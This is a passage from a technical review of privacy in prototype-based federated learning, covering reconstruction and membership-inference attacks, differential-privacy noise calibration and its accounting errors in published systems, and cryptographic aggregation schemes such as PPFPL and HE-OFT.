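The stronger attack in the paper's appendix trains a network to restore the originals, using the known encoder and images from the same distribution. On clothing pictures, it raised the score from 8.2 to 13.8 dB. The paper acknowledges that a diffusion model might do better still. It is also unclear how much the training objective helps. On CIFAR-10, dropping the terms meant to prevent reconstruction made the reconstructions slightly less similar to the originals, lowering SSIM from 0.42 to 0.36.

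Membership inference against FedPix was 49–58% accurate on CIFAR-10, which looks close to guessing, but the attack used only the classifier's outputs. The server could run a much better test because it knows the encoder and receives an encoded copy of every training image. It could encode a candidate photograph and check whether the result matches an upload. Two different photographs would almost never produce the same 192 numbers, so this test should identify members almost perfectly. Averaging many examples into a prototype would prevent an exact match.

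### Leakage when clients share only output scores

Sharing scores, as in FedMD, is called federated distillation. It is a useful precedent for prototypes because researchers also promoted it as a safer replacement for gradients before anyone had attacked it thoroughly. Clients send scores only for public images, so they never send anything computed directly from a private image.

Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Breaching FedMD*, nevertheless reconstructed private faces. Each class was a person, and the attacker was the server.

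1. The server trains its own model on the public images.
2. It trains an inversion network to turn a pair of score lists, one from its own model and one from the client's, back into the public image that produced them.
3. It works out what scores a private photograph of the target should produce. The client's model has seen such photographs, so it should be certain, while the server's model should be less sure.
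4. It feeds those scores into the inversion network, which produces a face.

Takahashi and colleagues counted a reconstruction as successful if it was more similar to the average of the target's private photographs than to anyone else's average or to any of the averaged public images. With ten clients and 200 targets, the attack on FedMD succeeded for 63.5% to 79% of targets across three face datasets. Success rates on two related systems ranged from 15% to 71.5%.

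The public data included masked, blurred or much younger pictures of the targets, which the server could also use to estimate how their faces should look. But leaving out that estimate barely changed the results on FedMD. The attack recovers a typical image of a class, not a particular photograph. When the class is one person, that image still shows what the person looks like, but for a class like pneumonia it would reveal much less. Takahashi and colleagues also found that gradients leaked more than scores.

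*Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) showed that scores also reveal the mix of classes in a client's data. A model trained mostly on cats and trucks gives those classes too much probability even when the image shows a horse. The server estimates the mix by averaging a client's predicted probabilities over public images spread evenly across the classes. When the clients' CIFAR-10 data were very uneven, the largest error in any class's share averaged 14 to 18 percentage points, compared with 57 for a random guess.

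For membership inference, the server adds the target record to the public set and compares the client's confidence on it with that of reference models. On evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, the attack found 22% of members in FedMD at a 1% false-positive rate, and up to 36% in another system, DS-FL. On Fashion-MNIST, it found only 2–3%. When clients refused to score images from their own training data, the attack still found more than 4% of members on CIFAR-10.

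The attack on FedMD had a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 51.8% in the 2023 survey. The data and networks differed, but the gap suggests that the survey's figure was low partly because its attack was weak. The membership results for prototypes come from a simple distance test, so they may also understate the leakage.

Shi and colleagues conclude that distillation leaks less than ordinary federated learning, but they compare figures from different papers. For CIFAR-100, they cite a membership inference accuracy of 92.1% for a server that attacks model updates and up to 75% for a client that attacks distillation. A client that attacks ordinary federated learning reaches 76.3%, so almost all of the difference disappears when the attacker is a client in both cases.

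### Which message leaks less in each setting

In the table, "proved" means that the result follows from the arithmetic above, and "measured" means that someone has run the relevant attacks.

| Setting | Which leaks less | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and updates together, against updates alone | Updates alone leak the same or less | Proved |
| One gradient on all the data, zero head, client lacks a class | Neither, if clients also send class shares with their prototypes | Proved |
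| The same, but the client has every class | The gradient, if clients also send class shares with their prototypes | Proved |
| One-example class with a fixed public encoder, against an update from many examples and epochs | Probably the update | The prototype exposes the exact embedding (proved); comparison not measured |
| Large classes, fixed encoder, unchanged data, many rounds | Probably prototypes | Repeated prototypes add nothing (proved); comparison not measured |
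| Large classes and private encoders that change every round | Probably prototypes | Unknown |
| Malicious server, clients that choose their own encoders | Probably prototypes | Near-exact recovery from gradients measured; prototypes not tested |
| Scores on public images, against model weights | Scores | Measured, but score-sharing models were less accurate |
| FedPix's small images, against model updates | Unclear | Reconstruction from updates not measured |

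## How much protection does adding noise to prototypes give?

Adding enough noise to a prototype puts a firm limit on what it reveals about any one example, which averaging alone cannot do. The noise does little harm when a class has several thousand examples, but much more when the class is small. For a class of 20 scans, a strict guarantee over twenty rounds requires a noise vector almost 40 times as long as the prototype, so what the client sends is close to random. Several published systems report protection that does much less harm, but their guarantees are incomplete.

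### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares two versions of a client's data that differ in one example. Suppose one version contains a particular patient's pneumonia scan, and the other has a different pneumonia scan in its place. A randomised method satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets D and D′ and every set of outputs S,

Pr[output from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from D′ is in S] + δ.

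At ε = 1, swapping the scan can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ, which researchers often set to 10⁻⁵.

This guarantee limits every membership attack, including future ones. If S contains the outputs that lead an attacker to flag the patient, the true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no attack can find more than 2.7% of members when ε = 1, or 55% when ε = 4. When ε = 8, the guarantee still allows an attack to find almost all members.

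Anything the server or another client calculates from a noisy prototype keeps the same guarantee, so the global prototypes need no further noise. But the guarantee covers a single example, so it is weaker for a patient with several scans in the class. With five scans, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for each scan become ε = 5 and a δ of up to about 0.003 for the patient.

### Clipping, averaging and adding noise

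The standard recipe has three steps.

1. The client clips each embedding to a maximum length R. With R = 10, it shrinks (12, 16), which has length 20, to (6, 8), and leaves (3, 4) alone.
2. It averages the n clipped embeddings. Swapping one example removes a vector no longer than R from the sum and adds another, so the sum changes by at most 2R and the average by at most 2R/n. This maximum change is called the sensitivity.
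3. It adds independent Gaussian noise to each entry of the average. The standard deviation is the sensitivity multiplied by a number z, the noise multiplier, which depends on ε and δ.

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact formula that Sk and colleagues use gives a multiplier of about 3.7. If the client releases a prototype in each of T rounds, it has to increase the multiplier by a factor of √T, because the server could average the T noisy copies and reduce the noise by the same factor. For twenty rounds, the multiplier is 16.7.

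The noise vector has a typical length of √d times the standard deviation, where d is the number of entries. If the vectors being averaged have a maximum length of R = 10, with d = 512 and 20 examples in the class, the sensitivity is 2 × 10 / 20 = 1. Over twenty rounds, the standard deviation in each round is 16.7, so the noise has a typical length of 16.7 × 22.6, or about 377. The prototype's length is at most 10, because it is an average of vectors no longer than that.

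| Examples in the class | Noise length, one release | Noise length in each of twenty releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,690 | 7,550 |
| 20 | 84 | 377 |
| 100 | 17 | 75 |
| 800 | 2.1 | 9.4 |

Small classes need more noise because the noise has to hide one example's share of the average, which is larger when there are fewer examples. The noise is as long as the longest possible prototype when a class has about 170 examples for one release, or about 755 for twenty releases. These thresholds are the same for any R because the noise grows in proportion to R.

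The noise harms a large class less than its length suggests. Telling two classes apart depends mostly on the direction from one prototype to the other, and the noise in any single direction is typically only about one standard deviation. Over twenty rounds, that standard deviation is 0.42 for a class with 800 examples, which leaves the prototype usable. For a class with 20 examples it is 16.7, which is more than the length of the prototype.

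Averaging over clients also reduces the noise, but only by a factor of the square root of the number of clients. If 20 hospitals each have 20 scans of a disease and each release one noisy prototype, the average of their prototypes has noise of length 84/√20, or about 19, which is still about twice the maximum length of a prototype.

The protection from noise, unlike the prototype's accuracy, does not depend on class size. In the inner-product test described earlier, a member shifts the average by at most R/n in the direction of its own embedding. After one release at ε = 1, the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of about 7.5R/n, so the gap between members and non-members is at most 0.13 standard deviations. Without noise, the gap for a class of 100 was 2.3 standard deviations, and the test found 47% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. With noise, it finds about 1.4% at the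 same rate. A hospital with a single scan of a disease gets the same protection, but the noise makes its prototype useless.

### One release or twenty

If the encoder and data don't change, releasing a prototype repeatedly conveys no more information than releasing it once. The server can average the twenty noisy prototypes for the class of 20, which reduces the noise from 377 to 84, the level a single release would have had.

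The prototypes change when clients retrain their encoders, and later ones may be more useful, but each is much noisier than a single release would be. A client could instead keep the noise at 84 in every round and accept a weaker guarantee, with an ε of about 5.4 for the twenty releases together instead of 1.

### Prototypes need less noise than gradients

For a given standard deviation, the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of entries, which favours prototypes because they have far fewer entries than gradients. Suppose a client has 400 images, 100 in each of four classes, and uses a ResNet-18 with about 11.7 million weights. If it clips each example's gradient to length C and releases the average at ε = 1, the noise has a length of about 64C. If it instead releases a prototype of 512 numbers for each class, the noise on each prototype has a length of about 1.7R.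 The client doesn't have to divide its privacy budget among the four classes, because replacing an image with another of the same class affects only that class's prototype.

The prototype would have an even larger advantage if it averaged all 400 images, as the gradient does. But the ratio of 64 to 1.7 exaggerates the likely difference in accuracy. Much of the gradient noise cancels over the many small steps of training, and drawing each batch at random lets a client add less noise per step for the same privacy guarantee.

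Wang, Bian and colleagues tested adding noise to both the models and the cluster centres that clients send in FedPLVM. For the models, they used DP-SGD (ε = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵), which clips each example's gradient and adds noise during training.

| What has noise | Average accuracy on five kinds of digit image |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.3% |
| Cluster centres | 68.5% |
| Models | 66.8% |
| Both | 66.2% |

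Adding noise to the centres lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 2.5 points for adding noise to the models. Most of the 0.8-point loss came from the harder images. Accuracy fell by two points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but barely changed on MNIST.

However, the two kinds of noise do not offer equal protection. Wang, Bian and colleagues added noise of a fixed size to the centres and did not clip the embeddings. Without a limit on an embedding's length, one unusual image could move a centre by any amount, so no fixed amount of noise gives a finite ε. Even with clipping, the standard method would need noise about 240 times as long as the longest possible centre to guarantee ε = 1, because each centre averaged only about five images and training took 50 rounds. The loss of 0.8 points therefore came from noise that blurs the centres somewhat but does not provide differential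 privacy.

### Putting less noise on useful features

The standard method adds the same amount of noise to every entry of a prototype, although some entries help separate the classes more than others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (April 2026) propose VPDR, which redistributes the noise and changes how clients clip.

To redistribute the noise, the client scores each feature by how much it varies between classes relative to how much it varies within them. It selects the top 20% of features from a noisy ranking, because the choice depends on private data. It then clips the selected and remaining features separately and adds less noise to the selected ones. With the default settings, noise on the selected features is about 39% lower than with the standard recipe, and noise on the rest is about 72% higher. The whole noise vector is about 56% longer, but if the selection is good, the features that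 best distinguish the classes receive less noise.

The second change deals with embeddings that are much shorter or longer than R. If most embeddings have length 5 and R is 20, the client adds four times as much noise as it would with R set to 5. If R is too small, clipping shrinks long embeddings and discards information about how much they differ in length. VPDR therefore adds a soft-clipping layer during local training, which multiplies each embedding z by

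R / (‖z‖ + 0.05R).

With R = 10, an embedding of length 40 shrinks to 9.9 and one of length 2 grows to 8. The classifier head could undo this rescaling by enlarging its weights. To discourage that, the client keeps a slowly updated copy of the head, applies it to the original embedding, and trains the current head to make similar predictions from the soft-clipped embedding.

The table shows average accuracy for FedProto over twenty rounds, with four clients that each hold a different kind of picture.

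| Dataset | Standard noise, ε = 1 | VPDR, ε = 1 | Standard noise, ε = 0.5 | VPDR, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 94.4% | 96.1% | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Office-Caltech | 90.8% | 93.4% | 89.6% | 92.6% |
| PACS | 90.6% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 92.1% |

VPDR raised average accuracy on all three datasets for FedProto and five other prototype methods. It did not always help on CIFAR-10, where FedPLVM's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 82.8% in one setting.

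The redistribution probably does not work for the reason given. In the default settings, the client caps every feature's score at 0.1. The score is a standard statistic, the F-ratio, which averages about 1 even for a feature unrelated to the class, so nearly all features would tie at the cap. The client then adds noise to the scores on a scale of

2 × 103 selected features × 0.1 × 20 rounds / 0.1 = 4,120,

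where the last 0.1 is the share of ε reserved for the selection. Noise in the thousands swamps any difference between scores of at most 0.1, so the client selects its "discriminative" features almost at random. Yet redistribution alone raised accuracy on Office-Caltech from 90.8% to 93.1%. Unless the code differs from the paper, something other than protecting useful features must explain the gain.

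### Do the noisy prototypes still help?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues do not report how accurate clients would be if they trained alone or exchanged prototypes without noise. Accuracy above 90% therefore does not show that the noisy prototypes helped. Each client fine-tunes a pretrained network and is tested on the same kind of picture it trained on, so it might be just as accurate without the exchange.

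Each Office-Caltech prototype is computed from about 19 images on average, so the noise needed for twenty rounds at ε = 1 would be about 40 times the clipping length. Averaging four clients' prototypes would reduce the noise only to about 20 times that length. The actual figure is uncertain because the paper gives the noise multiplier only up to an unspecified constant.

Halving ε doubles the noise, but it lowered FedProto's accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.2 points under the standard recipe. Such a small drop would be expected if the prototypes were contributing little. The pull towards the global prototypes also had a weight of only 0.1, so poor prototypes could not reduce accuracy much.

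In FedPCL, which relies more heavily on comparisons with prototypes, the same doubling of noise cut accuracy on Digits from 93.8% to 84.2%. On PACS at ε = 1, FedPCL scored 79.7% with standard noise, almost 11 points below FedProto. Its clients might have been more accurate if they had ignored the noisy prototypes.

Soft clipping raises a similar doubt because it changes each client's own training, so it could improve accuracy even if clients shared nothing. Without redistribution, it raised FedProto's accuracy on Office-Caltech to 92.9%, most of the full method's gain. A local-only baseline with soft clipping would show how much of this gain depends on sharing prototypes.

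### What attackers recover from noisy prototypes

Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated their reconstruction and membership attacks on prototypes with added noise. Without noise, every reconstruction's embedding was closest to the prototype of the correct class. The table gives the results for the standard recipe at ε = 1.

| Dataset | Images per prototype (approximate) | Reconstructions closest to the right class | Membership ROC-AUC |
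|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Caltech | 19 | 20% | 0.508 |
| PACS | 107 | 54% | 0.501 |
| Digits | Several hundred for most clients | 83% | 0.553 |

VPDR's results were much the same. The 20% figure for Office-Caltech is a better guide to how much class information survives the noise than to how much protection the noise gives, because the attacker already has the class labels. Guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time. If an attacker with the client's own encoder can do little better than that, the other clients are unlikely to learn much from the prototypes either.

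With noise, membership inference was close to chance on Office-Caltech and PACS, compared with ROC-AUCs of 0.673 and 0.564 without it. This is little evidence of protection beyond the formal guarantee, because the attack used the weak distance test and treated each round separately.

On Digits, the attack had a measured ROC-AUC of 0.553. If the noise multiplier was 16.7, the noise should keep any attack on a single round below about 0.52, so the result suggests leakage by another route. The attacker used the client's encoder, which had trained on the members, and adding noise to the prototypes does not hide what the encoder has memorised. Differences between the training and test images could also explain the result.

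### Errors in the privacy accounting

A privacy guarantee depends on correctly estimating how far one example can move the released values. The sensitivity of 2R/n assumes that swapping one example changes only that example's embedding, which is true in the first round. After that, the clients in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' system have trained their adapters on the same private images, so swapping one image can change the encoder and therefore every embedding in the class.

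Suppose swapping one of 800 scans alters training enough to move all the embeddings by 0.1 in the same direction. The prototype also moves by 0.1, which is four times the 0.025 that the noise is calibrated for when R = 10. In the worst case, the prototype could move by 2R rather than 2R/n. The stated ε therefore does not hold for the later rounds. A frozen public encoder avoids the problem.

The sensitivity bound that Wang, Zhang and colleagues use for cluster centres has a similar flaw. They set it to 2R divided by the number of examples in the cluster, but swapping one example can also change how the algorithm groups the others, which can move a centre much further. Sk and colleagues avoid this by dividing each class into four fixed groups, so a new example affects only its own group.

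A more basic error is to estimate the sensitivity from the private data, as Yashwanth, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) do in *Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers*. Their clients adapt a pretrained transformer by training prompts, which are short vectors inserted among its inputs. The model chooses a mixture of class-specific prompts for each image by comparing the image with global prototypes. Before sending a prototype, the client measures the distance from the class average to the farthest embedding, doubles it, divides it by the number of examples, and uses the result to set the noise.

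Suppose each embedding is a single number and a client has the values 1, 2 and 3. The average is 2 and the largest deviation is 1, so the estimated sensitivity is 0.67. At ε = 0.2, the noise scale is 3.3. If the client had 100 instead of 3, the average would be 34.3 and the noise scale 219. A released value of 300 would be unremarkable with the outlier and practically impossible without it, so the release can expose unusual patients, who most need protection.

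The proof of the guarantee doesn't account for this because it uses the largest deviation across both datasets, while the client can measure only the deviation in the dataset it has. The paper is also unclear on whether the average is the client's own or global. If it is the client's own, a class with one image has a deviation of zero and gets no noise.

Yashwanth and colleagues also do not add up ε over repeated releases. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, each client takes part in about five of the 100 rounds and sends prototypes from three layers each time. Even if every release satisfied ε = 0.2, the 15 releases would add up to ε = 3. The clients add no noise to their prompt updates.

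The noise lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.2 points, which Yashwanth and colleagues call a minimal effect. But accuracy may be a poor test of the noisy prototypes. When each CIFAR-100 client had only ten of the 100 classes, the full method raised accuracy from 83.6% to 95.5%. Without the clients' own class frequencies, which help choose the prompts, it reached only 84.0%. Nearly all the gain therefore depended on knowing which classes a client had, and clients can use that information locally without prototypes.

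Choosing the clipping length can also leak information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues try values of 5, 10, 15 and 20 and keep the one that works best, but do not count this search towards ε. The leak is probably small because there are only four values to choose from, but a strict guarantee would account for it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Adding noise to prototypes does not protect anything else the client sends. In *Towards Federated Clustering* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each client groups its unlabelled data and sends the mean and covariance of each cluster with added noise. It also sends a graph of how similar its examples are to one another. The paper says that differential privacy protects both messages, but its algorithm adds noise only to the cluster statistics. The graph has one row per example, so the server can at least count a client's records and see which ones are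 near-duplicates. An iterative version of the method applies the same ε in every round.

In the system that Sk and colleagues built, adding noise at ε = 1 reduced the ROC-AUC of their attack on the prototypes from 0.62 to 0.50. But the clients had already trained a shared encoder by exchanging unprotected model updates, and attacks on that encoder scored 0.55 to 0.58. An attacker would therefore do better to attack the encoder than the noisy prototypes.

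The guarantee also usually excludes class counts. The sensitivity of 2R/n assumes that the replacement example belongs to the same class, so the number of examples in each class stays fixed. The guarantee therefore protects what a patient's scan looks like but not the number of pneumonia patients at the hospital. An attacker who knows the diagnosis of every patient but one could use that number to learn whether the last patient has pneumonia.

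A server that knows how the noise is set can infer the class sizes even if clients withhold them, because the amount of noise depends on the class size n. With R = 10 and twenty rounds at ε = 1, a noisy prototype of length 377 must come from a class of about 20. The length of a random vector with 512 entries varies by only about 3%, so the server can estimate the size of a small class almost exactly. To hide class sizes, a client would have to add the same amount of noise to every class, enough to protect the smallest class it might have, and send a noisy vector even for classes it lacks.

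### Two designs that release prototypes once

Two systems from July 2026 release prototypes only once, so they don't have to divide the privacy budget among many rounds. Their clipping and grouping are also more carefully chosen than those of most of the systems above.

Sk and colleagues compute their prototypes after the shared encoder has finished training. Each embedding has 64 numbers instead of 512, which makes the noise almost three times shorter. However, dividing each class into four groups makes the noise on each group's average four times longer. At ε = 1, the noise is longer than the clipping length unless each group has at least about 60 examples, or about 240 per class.

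The server uses the noisy prototypes to generate artificial embeddings and trains a classifier on them to recognise abnormal cases from chest X-rays and heart recordings. When it sampled directly from the prototypes, the classifier's average ROC-AUC on real test data was 0.951 without noise and 0.944 at ε = 4, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Training on real embeddings gave up to 0.983, so replacing the patients' embeddings with prototypes lowered the ROC-AUC more than adding noise to the prototypes did. The task has only two classes, though, so it does not test how noise affects recognition of a rare disease.

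The attack on these prototypes was already close to chance at ε = 8, with a ROC-AUC of 0.509. As with gradients, stopping a known attack took much less noise than a meaningful privacy guarantee requires.

Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) use a frozen public encoder in *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning*, so no client's data can affect how another example is embedded. They also choose the clipping length R without looking at private data. The encoder's design implies that embeddings should have a length of about √d, and they set R to 3√d. This requires about three times as much noise as a tight bound would.

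Each client sends the sum of its clipped embeddings for each class and a second sum describing how the features vary together. A secure aggregation protocol combines the clients' sums, and the server adds noise to the totals. The server then generates artificial images from the noisy totals and trains a model on them. Hoefler and colleagues report that this model is competitive with models from one-round methods that have no formal privacy guarantee.

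Adding noise once to a total leaves much less noise than having every client add its own. In the earlier example of 20 hospitals with 20 scans each, one release at ε = 1 left noise of length 19 in the average. Adding the noise once would leave 4.2. But with 512 features, the second sum has 262,144 entries, and its noise relative to its maximum size is about 23 times that of the first sum, so it needs far more data.

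The saving also changes who the guarantee protects against. In Hoefler and colleagues' algorithm, the server adds the noise after it receives the exact totals, so differential privacy protects against people who receive the artificial images but not against the server. If only one hospital has patients with a particular disease, the total the server receives for that disease is that hospital's own sum.

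## Can the server be kept from seeing individual prototypes?

The server needs only the total of the clients' prototypes to compute a global prototype, so cryptography can hide each client's own prototype from it. Secure aggregation does this with little overhead. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read, can also hide the total, but with much more overhead. Once someone decrypts the total for a class, the encryption no longer protects a client that is the only one with that class, because the total is that client's prototype. FedHide's clients instead send a substitute for the true prototype, but an attacker who knows the formula for the substitute can probably recover the true prototype.

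### Adding sums and counts

For each class, a client sends the sum of its embeddings and the number of examples instead of the average embedding. Hospital A's three pneumonia embeddings add up to (9, 3, 6), and hospital B has only one, (7, 1, 2). Appending the counts gives (9, 3, 6, 3) and (7, 1, 2, 1).

The hospitals agree on four random numbers, say (50, −20, 31, 8). A adds them to its sum and count and sends (59, −17, 37, 11), while B subtracts them from its sum and count and sends (−43, 21, −29, −7). The server adds the two messages to get (16, 4, 8, 4), then divides the first three numbers by the fourth, the total count, to get the global prototype, (4, 1, 2). It never sees either hospital's sum or count, but with only two hospitals, each can still subtract its own share from the total to find the other's.

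Hoefler and colleagues have clients send sums rather than averages because the server would need each client's count to weight averages. The totals are also the same however the examples are divided among clients. *Capture Global Feature Statistics for One-Shot Federated Learning* (Guan, Zhou and Gu, 2025) builds a classifier from such totals and a fixed public encoder. The classifier scored 64.0% on CIFAR-10 at all three levels of class skew tested, while a single round of FedAvg scored between 14% and 52%.

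However, Guan and colleagues' algorithm applies secure aggregation only to the counts, to hide each client's class labels. The server still receives each client's sums unprotected, and a sum of zero shows that the client has no examples of the class. Clients need to protect the sums as well.

Clients should need little computation to mask their prototypes, because a set of prototypes can be thousands of times shorter than a model update and so requires far fewer random numbers.

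### The size of an encrypted prototype

Homomorphic encryption makes messages much larger. A common scheme, CKKS, encrypts a list of numbers at once and allows approximate addition and multiplication. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025), a feature vector of 768 numbers becomes an encrypted message of about 326 KB, roughly 100 times its unencrypted size. That message has room for 4,096 numbers, so a client could pack five such vectors into it and reduce the overhead to about 20 times.

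### PPFPL

*PPFPL* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) encrypts prototypes with CKKS and also screens out clients that train on tampered data. A trusted key centre creates two key pairs, one for a server called the Verifier and one that all the clients share. A second server, the Aggregator, has no secret key.

1. Each client scales its prototypes to length 1, encrypts them with the Verifier's public key and sends them to the Aggregator.
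2. The Aggregator averages the encrypted prototypes for each class and computes the cosine similarity between each prototype and the average, all under encryption.
3. It multiplies each prototype, entry by entry, by a random vector and sends the result to the Verifier with a disguised similarity score. The Verifier decrypts both, gives suspicious prototypes a weight of zero, and encrypts the results with the clients' public key.
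4. The Aggregator removes the random vector, computes the weighted average under encryption and sends it to the clients, who decrypt it.

Clients therefore see the global prototypes, and neither server is supposed to see any prototype. The security argument assumes that the two servers do not collude. It covers collusion among clients, but not between a client and a server. After step 3, the Aggregator holds every client's individual prototype, encrypted under a key that all the clients have. If one hospital gave the Aggregator that key, the Aggregator could decrypt every other hospital's prototype.

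The algorithm also appears to use the same random vector for every client. Ignoring the scaling to length 1, suppose two clients' prototypes are (3, 1, 2) and (7, 1, 2) and the random vector is (2, 5, 3). The Verifier sees (6, 5, 6) and (14, 5, 6), so it can tell that the last two entries match. If it learned one client's prototype, it could calculate the random vector and then everyone else's prototypes. Using a separate random vector for each client would prevent this.

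In PPFPL, each client spent 0.62 seconds per round on encryption and 0.40 seconds on decryption, compared with 1.72 and 1.35 seconds for a scheme that encrypts gradients with CKKS. These times exclude the servers' work. Sending prototypes unencrypted would avoid both steps. Zhang, Yu and colleagues count the numbers a client sends rather than the size of the encrypted message. Ten prototypes of 512 numbers take 20 KB unencrypted and would need two encrypted messages of 326 KB each. PPFPL probably needs larger messages, because comparing encrypted scores takes many multiplications.

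Most of this machinery exists for the screening, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.6% to 83.6% when a fifth of the clients trained on tampered images. A federation that trusts its members could skip the screening and just add up encrypted sums.

### HE-OFT

Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026), in *HE-OFT*, go further and never decrypt the totals. Their clients send changes to a classifier head instead of prototypes. Each client starts from the same public encoder, trains a small adapter and the head, and keeps the adapter private. For each class, it multiplies the change in the head's row by the number of examples it has of that class, then encrypts the result and the count and sends both. The server adds the messages and divides by the class totals, as it would with sums of embeddings, but without decrypting anything.

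No one holds the whole secret key; each client has a share, and decryption requires a set number of clients to cooperate (all of them in the tests). The class totals stay encrypted because otherwise all the clients but one could subtract their own counts from the totals and learn how many examples of each class the last client has. Each client's total number of examples is public.

To classify an input, a client computes the input's features, encrypts them and sends them to the server. The server applies the encrypted head and finds the highest-scoring class without decrypting anything. The other clients then help convert the answer so that only the client that asked can read it. The federation also decrypts one choice between two versions of the model, one with the clients' adapters and one without.

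| | PPFPL | HE-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| What clients encrypt | Prototypes scaled to length 1 | Count-weighted changes to the classifier head, and class counts |
| Who can decrypt | The Verifier, with one key; any client, with another | Only clients acting together |
| Result in the clear | Global prototypes, to all clients | A predicted class, to the client that asked |
| Client's upload | Size not reported | 12 to 44 MiB, once |
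| Running time | 1.02 s per client per round | 4.2 s to divide by the class totals; 443 to 1,713 s per prediction |

Without encryption, the HE-OFT upload would be about 25 KB for four classes and 615 KB for 100. Encryption makes it roughly 500 times larger for four classes and 75 times larger for 100. Each client also sends 344 MiB once to set up the keys. Encrypting prototypes with the same scheme would require an upload of about 24 MiB for 100 classes instead of 44 MiB, because clients would not have to send two versions of the head.

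Predictions are slow mainly because the server has to compare encrypted scores. On one processor core, a prediction took 443 seconds with four classes and 1,713 seconds with 100. Kanpak and colleagues estimate 56 to 255 seconds with a graphics processor. A four-class query that returned the scores themselves would take 2.6 seconds, but 769 such answers would be enough to reconstruct the head. Encryption did not lower accuracy in the team's check, where all 32 encrypted answers matched the unencrypted model's.

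The guarantee holds only if the server is honest. A malicious server could ask the clients to decrypt a row of the head, or a single client's upload, and they could not tell this from a legitimate request. The tested version also adds less noise during decryption than its security proof requires. Someone who controlled the server and a client could repeat one query about 500,000 times, average out the noise and recover the secret key. Kanpak and colleagues recommend adding more noise and checking for repeated queries.

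Prototypes could work in a similar system if the encoder is fixed. The prototype p nearest to an embedding x is the one that maximizes x · p − ‖p‖²/2, a linear score like a classifier head's. But FedProto's clients have to decrypt the global prototypes because they use them as training targets in every round.

### Classes with only one holder

A class can have only one holder even in a federation of more than two or three clients. Kanpak and colleagues divided bank customers' questions on 77 topics among ten clients, and in two of three random splits one topic ended up with a single client.

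They also tested what an attacker could learn about such a class by decrypting the head. They estimated an average embedding from each of 570 class rows and compared it with the clients' examples. For classes with one holder, the estimate's cosine similarity to the nearest example of the right class was only 0.012 higher than its similarity to the nearest example of another class. This is reassuring about classifier heads, but a prototype made from one scan matches that scan's embedding exactly.

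A federation could refuse to decrypt a class total unless at least, say, five clients hold the class. To count the holders, each client would submit an encrypted 1 for every class it has and an encrypted 0 for the rest, and the clients would decrypt the sum for each class first. The rule would exclude the rarest diseases, for which hospitals may have the most to gain from cooperating. Dishonest clients could also defeat it by claiming classes they don't have.

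Decrypting totals repeatedly is also risky, because comparing the totals from two rounds can expose a client that missed one of them. Kanpak and colleagues cite an attack on model updates that found 25.3% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate by combining rounds, compared with 0.18% from a single snapshot. They give this as a reason to have each client contribute only once.

### Hiding which classes a client has

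Even if prototypes are encrypted, the server can see which classes a client sent them for. To hide this, the client must send an entry for every class, with encrypted or masked zeros for the classes it lacks. In FedProto's CIFAR-10 experiment, a client with four classes would then send 5,130 numbers, including a count for each class, instead of 2,048. With 1,000 classes, its message would be about 250 times as long as without the zero entries, which could eliminate most of the size advantage over sending model updates.

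HE-OFT incurs this overhead, as each client uploads a row for every class. If no client has a class, the server would have to divide by zero, so the federation needs either a public list of the classes it covers or an extra encrypted comparison.

PPFPL cannot use zeros this way because its servers check that every prototype has length 1 and remove any client that fails. The check stops malicious clients from enlarging their prototypes. A client would have to invent a prototype for each class missing from its data, which would distort the average.

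### When the server needs individual prototypes

Secure aggregation works only if the server's task is to add. FedTGP needs more than a total, because its server trains each global prototype against the clients' individual ones. Other systems have the same problem:

- In *Federated style aware transformer aggregation of representations* (2025), the server labels each prototype with the client it came from and runs a neural network over the whole set to decide how much weight each client gets.
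- *FedAPA* (2025), for counting people from Wi-Fi signals, compares clients' prototypes in pairs so that each client learns mainly from similar ones. The server also sends the full set of uploaded prototypes to every client, so hiding them from the server alone would achieve little.
- The server in *FedP3E* (2025), which detects malware, groups individual prototypes into clusters. Clients add noise before sending them, so the protection does not depend on hiding the messages.

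In FKPL, by Wu, Ji and colleagues, secure aggregation could protect the prototypes, because the server only averages them within each group of clients. The server also trains a classifier on the virtual features, which secure aggregation could not protect because training requires far more than addition.

Servers can do some of this work under encryption, as PPFPL's comparisons show. *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning via Distributed Expectation-Maximization over Metadata* (2026) groups similar clients this way. The server adds the encrypted summaries within each group, but it cannot read the sum, so it sends out the encrypted sum and the group's size. The paper attributes the manageable delay entirely to using short summaries instead of model weights. Prototypes are also short, so clustering them under encryption may be practical, but training a neural network on encrypted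 prototypes would be much harder.

### FedHide's substitute prototypes

Adding prototypes together would not help the clients in *FedHide*, because each holds a different class, such as its owner's face or voice. Each client needs some version of the others' prototypes so that it can push its own away from them. Otherwise, all the clients' embeddings could collapse to the same point.

The client sends a substitute:

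substitute = αw + (1 − α)u, rescaled to length 1.

Here w is the client's true prototype, which also has length 1. To get u, the client averages the K substitutes from other clients that are closest to w and rescales the result to length 1. A smaller α hides more of w. Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8), u = (1, 0) and α = 0.1. The mixture is (0.96, 0.08), which becomes (0.997, 0.083) after rescaling and points in almost the same direction as u.

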